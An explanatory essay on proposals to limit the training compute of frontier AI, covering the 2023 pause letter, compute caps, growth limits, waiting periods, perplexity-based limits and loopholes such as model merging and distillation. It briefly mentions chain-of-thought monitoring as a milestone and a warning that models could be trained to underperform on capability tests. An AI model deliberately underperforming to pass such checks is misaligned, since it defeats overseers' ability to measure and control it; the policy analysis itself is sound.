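# Limiting the growth of computing power used to train frontier AI: would it work, and who should decide?

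## Where the proposal comes from and what training compute is

Developers make modern AI systems by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This computing power is called "compute", and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to make it. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A limit would be a voluntary or legal rule that slows or stops this growth. Supporters think that bigger training runs produce more capable and more dangerous systems, and that society needs more time to prepare. Some opponents doubt that a limit would slow AI much or that rivals would follow it. Others think the delay would do more harm than good.

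The idea entered public debate through two texts in early 2023. In February, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most of the essay defends gradual release, and OpenAI rejected stopping AGI forever as neither possible nor desirable. But it also wrote that "at some point" developers might need "independent review before starting to train future systems", and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

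OpenAI worded this sentence cautiously, without naming a date, a rate of growth or a reviewer. It said more firmly that developers should submit to independent audits before they release a system, that public standards should determine when to stop a training run, and that major governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, replied on 22 March with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute quoted OpenAI's sentence and answered, "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.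 During the pause, work on existing systems could continue, and developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

The answer does not quite match the OpenAI sentence it quotes. OpenAI had written about an agreement to limit a rate, under which training compute would keep rising, but more slowly. The Institute wanted a standstill at the level of GPT-4. Someone could easily accept one of these and reject the other. The letter also gave no measure of "more powerful", as Kahn (2023) pointed out at the time in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) supplied one. It said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could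 apply to every run above some threshold.

The Institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories. The letter had about 1,100 signatures when the press began covering it, and later reached 31,810. The Institute admitted that people had maliciously added others' names to the early list, and it tightened its checks.

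No pause followed. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, would not commit to one. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his reason, "if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments. Kahn reported that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea and also saw no way to enforce it without governments. Other critics disliked the letter for nearly opposite reasons. The linguist Emily Bender thought that it fed AI hype and that the real harms lay in concentrated power and a polluted supply of information. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that it would help the companies it was meant to restrain. A year later the Institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped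 up. By then governments had done a good deal, including passing a European AI law and issuing an American order on sharing safety test results, but they had not imposed a moratorium.

In June 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, raised the possibility of a pause again, this time over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes this as a more rational version of the fear of 2023, and notes that humans are still around. In November 2026 companies made their own proposals.

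### What training compute counts

A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with input text. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

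Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The distinction matters for any limit because slow chips can reach the same total as fast ones if they run for long enough. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public records on training compute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 670 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 24 days.

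Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest, the model learns to predict a vast body of text or other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. It does not count towards training compute, but it uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

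For years, pre-training accounted for nearly all training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. This changed around September 2024 with "reasoning models", whose post-training teaches them to work through a problem at length. Developers found that tripling the small amount of compute used in post-training helped at least as much as tripling the large amount used in pre-training. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. A rule that counted only pre-training would therefore miss the part of training compute that developers have lately been expanding fastest. The transparency guidance that *What Carries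 Forward?* (2026) reproduces avoids this by asking for the final model's compute "across all model stages", to one significant figure.

The usual figure for training compute covers the final training run but leaves out the experiments that prepare for it. Epoch AI found that at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than half of the compute used in research and development. When a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger. Epoch AI leaves that question open, but whoever drafts a legal limit will have to answer it.

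### How outsiders estimate it

For language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token to make its guess, it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter, in effect one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding the other 4.

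For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure in *UberWeb* (2026) and about a twelfth of the estimate for GPT-4. The multiplier of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8, which would put Qwen3-8B between 1.4 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for each token, so a model with a very large total number of parameters can take fairly little compute to train.

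Developers of closed models often don't disclose the two numbers the formula needs. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the hardware if it can, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4. If it lacks those details too, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Errors of this size matter little for a trend that spans many powers of ten, but they are too large for enforcing a limit.

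### The growth so far

Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models show the scale of the change.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training compute rose about a billionfold in the thirteen years between AlexNet and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Better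 chips offset only part of the expense, and the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train.

It is hard to say how far the trend has continued into 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though the model was over a year old. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. A company may have trained a model at that scale without disclosing it. The chips are available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Developers may instead have used the extra capacity for experiments and inference.

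No public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 could decide the matter. The closest is a forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), which suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of this year, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. The figure is an informed guess based on what current hardware could train and serve, and no company has disclosed such a number.

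### The questions a limit raises

One can accept all of these figures and still oppose a limit, because the case for it rests on several claims, and some of them could be false. The first is that holding down training compute would slow the growth in what AI systems can do. GPT-5 is an early reason to doubt this, because OpenAI improved its product with what was probably a smaller training run. Even if a limit does slow AI, the delay has to be worth its drawbacks, which include waiting longer for AI's benefits and whatever happens when the limit ends.

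Another problem is Pichai's worry about competitors, since a developer or country that stops while its rivals carry on may achieve nothing except to fall behind. A limit therefore has to hold among competitors, who are unlikely to trust it unless outsiders can check who is complying. Independent review before training, the less quoted half of OpenAI's sentence, is also difficult because the reviewer must judge a model that does not exist yet.

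OpenAI and the Institute differed on who should decide, a disagreement that would remain even if everyone were sure that a limit would work. OpenAI imagined an agreement among the leading developers. The Institute wanted governments to step in if the companies failed to act, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

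## Caps, growth limits, pauses and speed limits: what each would restrict

"Limiting compute" can mean several different rules, and a developer could obey one while doing what another forbids. It is hard to settle who should decide without knowing which of these rules they would be deciding on.

### Ceilings on the size of a training run

A compute cap is a fixed ceiling on the training compute of any one model. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a company may train as many models as it likes, as long as none uses more than 10²⁷ operations. It may also buy more chips for inference and look for methods that get more out of each operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year.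 If this continued for three years, a model trained at the cap could match one that would need 27 times as much compute with today's methods.

A growth limit is a ceiling that rises by a set factor each year. This is what OpenAI had in mind in 2023. If the ceiling starts at C and the yearly factor is g, then:

ceiling after t years = C × gᵗ

The table starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what xAI used for Grok 4. It compares the recent trend of fivefold growth a year with a limit of twofold growth a year and with a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP.

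| Years from start | Fivefold trend, no limit (FLOP) | Twofold growth limit (FLOP) | Fixed cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

If the fivefold trend continues, the largest run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP after about 1.9 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 5). With twofold growth, it takes about 4.3 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 2). Under the cap, no run would reach that size. The cap would have no effect for about five months, until the largest run had doubled in size, and would then stop growth altogether. The growth limit is stricter than the cap for the first year and looser after that.

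Whoever drafts a growth limit must also decide whether to set one ceiling for all developers or a separate one for each. Under a single ceiling, a company that has fallen behind may jump straight to the limit. If each company's ceiling is a multiple of the computing power used for its own last model, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the rule lasts. OpenAI's sentence could mean either kind of limit.

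If a cap rises over time, regulators can adjust the rate and slow growth further as they learn more. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can tell in advance when a slowdown would do the most good, so a complete stop is likely to come at the wrong time. But a rising cap will eventually pass any level that someone considers dangerous, so it only helps if people use the extra time well.

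### Pauses

A moratorium, or pause, bans an activity temporarily. The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have worked much like a temporary cap at the level of GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies could still have trained smaller models.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a stricter kind of pause. It suggests that the American government could temporarily forbid any improvement in the capabilities of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce this is to make companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave no chips for training. Companies could still stock up on training data for when the pause ends, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run the models they have.

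The same group also proposes a softer version, in which a company must devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Unlike a cap, this rule restricts experiments as well as final training runs. But because the limit is a percentage, a company that bought twenty times as many chips could use as much compute for capabilities as it had in total before the rule.

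### Limits on speed and on later training

A FLOP/s limit restricts how fast a cluster of linked chips may compute. Developers could still run a slower cluster for longer, or run several separate clusters. Taken literally, the limit also restricts inference, because a chip's speed does not depend on what it is computing. A rule could, however, exempt chips that can only run trained models.

Scher and colleagues use a speed limit to back up a cap. They would ban clusters larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty bans training, so few people would try to evade the ban this way. The speed limit does much less to protect the draft's ban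 on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, because the same cluster would reach that amount in about ten weeks.

Post-training compute would have a separate limit because a fairly small amount of it can add a lot of capability, as it did with reasoning models. The limit would still allow minor adjustments to a model. Developers could also improve results without changing the model's parameters, by writing better prompts or letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

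### The thresholds that people have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four contain numbers: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, 2025).

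| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters faster than (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring for clusters faster than (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
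| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The same compute threshold can trigger different rules. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban a training run, while Aguirre would require a licence for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a still milder use, in which crossing a threshold prompts closer scrutiny of a model but does not by itself decide what happens next, because training compute is only a rough guide to how harmful a model may be. This is a good argument against treating a threshold as a measure of danger. It is a weaker argument against a cap meant to slow AI development, because such a cap can work even if it sometimes stops a harmless model.

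The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, and openly defend it as a rollback rather than a freeze. GPT-4 took about 21 times that much compute, Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, and even the small Qwen3-8B would exceed the limit. They expect better methods to make future models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP considerably more capable than today's. They also think that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They cite two precedents: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than four thousand warheads each.

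The comparison with scrapped battleships is imperfect, because the draft would roll back new training but let people keep using existing AI systems, including models far above the limit. For some years, the most capable models available might therefore be ones that companies had trained before the treaty.

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP may be a slight rollback. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026 is about right, at least one company has already crossed that limit. Judged only by the largest run on the public record, which is half the size of the limit, the ban would be a freeze with a little room for growth.

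*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the same cap as Aguirre, 10²⁷ operations, but a lower speed limit. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit, about 100,000 H100s, could reach the cap in 116 days at full speed. At the limit in *A Narrow Path*, about 10,000 H100s, the same run would take more than three years. The lower speed limit would therefore keep most developers well below the total they are nominally allowed.

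### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals of their own, and neither asked for a compute cap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggested instead that a law for frontier developers include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a model much more capable than its earlier ones would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models. An expert agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

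During the wait, this rule bars the company from using its newest model to work on the next one. It does not limit training compute, so the company may start another training run of any size, and its staff may continue research using the previous model. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls this experimental.

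The delay might be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI progress would speed up as AI takes over more of the research. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Their figures come from a single simulation and depend heavily on the assumed speed of automated research. But their explanation is plausible without the simulation, because being one model behind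 would slow researchers only slightly if new models come out often and improve in small steps.

The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait, with only models trained at least about nine months earlier allowed to help with AI research. It says this would also let the public use a model before the model helped build its successor. It admits that auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether that counts as AI research. Exempting safety work makes their job harder, since much research improves both safety and capability. The group would keep exemptions only if they did not prove too easy for companies to exploit.

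### Limits on capability

A capability limit restricts what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It would therefore cover models that better methods make more capable without exceeding a compute cap. Amodei prefers a capability limit for that part of his plan. An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or use of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify what the thresholds should be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would set an absolute limit by permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI.

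Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a similar proposal on the same day as Amodei. In a statement for OpenAI, they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each of a series of thresholds, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the lowest threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor what the model was doing. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

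Capability limits are difficult to apply because developers usually find out what a model can do after training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities. To address this, OpenAI relies partly on perplexity, a measure developers can track during training.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the measure uses only the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

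log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that methods such as reinforcement learning mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and he published OpenAI's own scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the scores come from a fixed sample of the company's code, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about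 0.76, models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for those models. A limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place, because such a small change in the score accompanies a large difference in ability.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to today's monitors of "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects new abilities to appear as the score falls from 0.70 to 0.68 during training, but does not know what they will be. A developer can therefore stop training at an agreed score without knowing which abilities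 it is avoiding.

Pachocki acknowledges the weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. He believes developers could find a way to compare scores if they agreed to be open about their results. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not register chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models far more capable. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

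Comparing companies is also difficult because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one company's method cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the first model's log-perplexity is 1.00, the second's will be 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but it would not correct for differences in training data. A company whose models had seen a lot of code similar to the test would still look more advanced than it was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

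The omission of post-training seems to me the more serious problem for a limit, and OpenAI's own graph shows why.

The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reasoning models arrived in that time. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. thezvi also quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute for pacing AI because it also captures gains in efficiency. Both points are right, and they support OpenAI's decision to use perplexity only alongside other tests. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could deliberately train its models to do badly on those other tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

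### What counts towards a limit

A compute limit avoids most of these measurement problems, but it needs rules for counting operations. One of the simpler rules covers numerical precision, since chips perform more operations per second with lower-precision numbers. Scher and colleagues would convert the total to a standard 16-bit format or count the operations as performed, whichever gives the higher figure, so that a developer gains no allowance by switching to 8-bit numbers.

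**Reinforcement learning as large as pre-training.** Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ exceeds a cap of 10²⁷, but a rule that counted only pre-training would allow the model. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts both stages as training. It also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, so a developer that used 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training could not use as much for reinforcement learning.

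**Continued training of an old model.** A company might keep training a model it built before the limit took effect. If the cap counted all of the model's past training, a model already above the cap could not receive even a small correction. If the count restarted at zero, the company could add a full cap's worth of training to a model that was already too large. Scher and colleagues would instead treat any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which they limit to 10²³ FLOP. That would add 0.02% to the training compute of a model the size of Grok 4. Because the limit applies to each run, inspectors would have to watch for companies that did many runs in a row.

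Developers can stay under a cap on individual training runs by training several copies of a model separately, on different data, and then averaging their parameters or joining them into one larger model. Merging takes hardly any computation. Ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would each be legal under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the merged model would contain the results of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Regulators could instead count all the training that contributed to the final parameters, but they would need records of where each part came from, and runs small enough to escape monitoring may leave none.

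**Distillation**, in which a large "teacher" model writes training data for a smaller "student", is the case Epoch AI leaves open. A teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before a treaty could pass on some of its ability to a student trained with less than 10²⁴. Counting only the student's training ignores where much of its ability came from. Counting all of the teacher's training as well would put almost any new model trained on web text over the cap, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by AI. Scher and colleagues partly address this through inspection. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see the training data and code, and could approve only methods on an agreed list.

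Distillation also makes the rule for reinforcement learning harder to apply. In reinforcement learning, a model normally learns from its own attempts at a task. A company could instead have one model produce the attempts, keep the good ones, and train another model on them later. Producing the attempts would look like ordinary inference, which no cap on training compute covers, and the company could pay an outside firm to produce them. The AI Futures Project spotted this loophole in its own proposal, and would close it by banning frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their models produce for customers.

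## The argument for limiting compute growth

The case for limiting compute, whether by a cap, a growth limit or a pause, rests on five premises:

1. Growth in compute drives growth in what AI systems can do, so holding back compute would slow AI.
2. People would use the time gained to reduce the risks.
3. That reduction in risk would be worth more than the delay costs.
4. The limit would bind every company and country that matters.
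5. Outsiders could check that they were complying.

Someone who finds each premise likely may still reject the conclusion, because the argument needs all five. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 33%. The premises aren't independent, though, since companies are more willing to accept a limit if they can check on their rivals. A premise can also be partly true. A limit that slows AI only a little may still be worth having if its drawbacks are very small.

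### How compute affects capability

Researchers can predict fairly well how much a language model improves when its developers use more training compute. They measure the improvement by the model's loss, which is another name for log-perplexity. Loss falls along a curve called a scaling law:

loss = E + k × C⁻ᵇ

C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The constants k and b describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and researchers estimate them by training many models of different sizes.

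In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known estimates, based on more than 400 models. Their results imply that E is about 1.69, k about 1,100 and b about 0.154 if a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data. All their models used less compute than the amount in the first row of this table, so the table's figures are extrapolations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | Total loss |
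|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.08 | 1.77 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E. To keep improving their models at a steady rate, developers must therefore keep multiplying their compute. At the recent rate of fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If a limit allowed compute only to double each year, the same increase would take about 40 months.

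The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do. Increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.08. The evidence that such small changes matter is historical, as models with lower loss have turned out to be better at a very wide range of tasks. The essayist Gwern drew this lesson from the GPT models, arguing that problems in small neural networks vanish when developers make the networks very large and train them on enough data.

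Some people at OpenAI had reached a similar view before any GPT models existed. In *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, Roose describes an unpublished 2017 essay by Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the company. Amodei told his colleagues that they were being too clever, and that the best way to make AI more intelligent was to train bigger, more general models.

OpenAI's chief scientist still holds much the same view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that increasing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence. He accepts that researchers have invented important new methods, but sees these largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", and says that progress in methods tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, limiting compute would also slow the invention of better methods.

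One reason to believe him is that some methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Under a low cap, developers might never discover the larger gain. Davidson still thinks this effect is probably not a big obstacle to rapid progress through better software.

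Pachocki's claim about "access to compute" covers more than the final training run, because researchers also need chips for experiments. A cap on the size of a model would not restrict that use. His argument therefore supports limiting a company's total computing power more than it supports limiting its largest run.

GPT-5, which improved on GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run, shows why the difference matters. Pachocki's claim is about trends over several years, so GPT-5 doesn't refute it. Expanding post-training improved models with relatively little compute, and developers can expect to use up such opportunities as post-training itself comes to need much more. But a limit that lasts only a year or two could easily coincide with a period when developers are still exploiting one of these opportunities, and the size of the largest runs is then a poor guide to how fast AI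 is improving.

Another possibility is that data matters more than compute. Dwarkesh, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data. Companies pay human experts to produce examples in one field after another. They also use compute to make data, because in reinforcement learning a model's own successful attempts become training material. As evidence, Dwarkesh notes that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't easily copy its developers' training techniques, so he infers that data must account for most of the improvement.

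Even if Dwarkesh is right, compute still matters, because generating and checking millions of attempts takes a lot of it. But developers could do much of that work as inference, which an ordinary training cap wouldn't cover, and no compute limit would restrict hiring experts.

Some prominent researchers doubt that scaling alone is enough, but premise 1 doesn't require it to be. If the next breakthrough needs both a new idea and a big computer, withholding the computer still delays it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

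The companies' explanation for the recent acceleration is a more serious problem for a training cap. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Pachocki calls automated research a more dramatic way of turning compute into intelligence. But this compute runs automated researchers and their experiments, and little of it has to go into one big training run.

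Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a simulation by the AI Futures Project in which delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continued, put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about automated research. Still, it shows how premise 1 could be true of compute in general even if a limit on training runs achieved very little. The premise is much stronger for a limit on all the compute a company uses to improve its models, which Lifland's group prefers.

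### Why time might be short

The second premise is that people would use a delay for safety work. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough of it at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will not be catastrophic. Using AI to do safety research would help, but developers would still need time to do the research and check the results.

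Recursive self-improvement could shorten each stage, because new models might arrive faster while people assess them at the same speed as before. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that present progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and expects the next few years to bring advances at least as large as those since 2023.

The companies have published some evidence of how much they use AI agents in their own research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the agents' effort and doesn't mean that research was moving three or four times as fast. In over half the cases where agents succeeded at a task of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. Researchers also delegated very little of the high-level planning.

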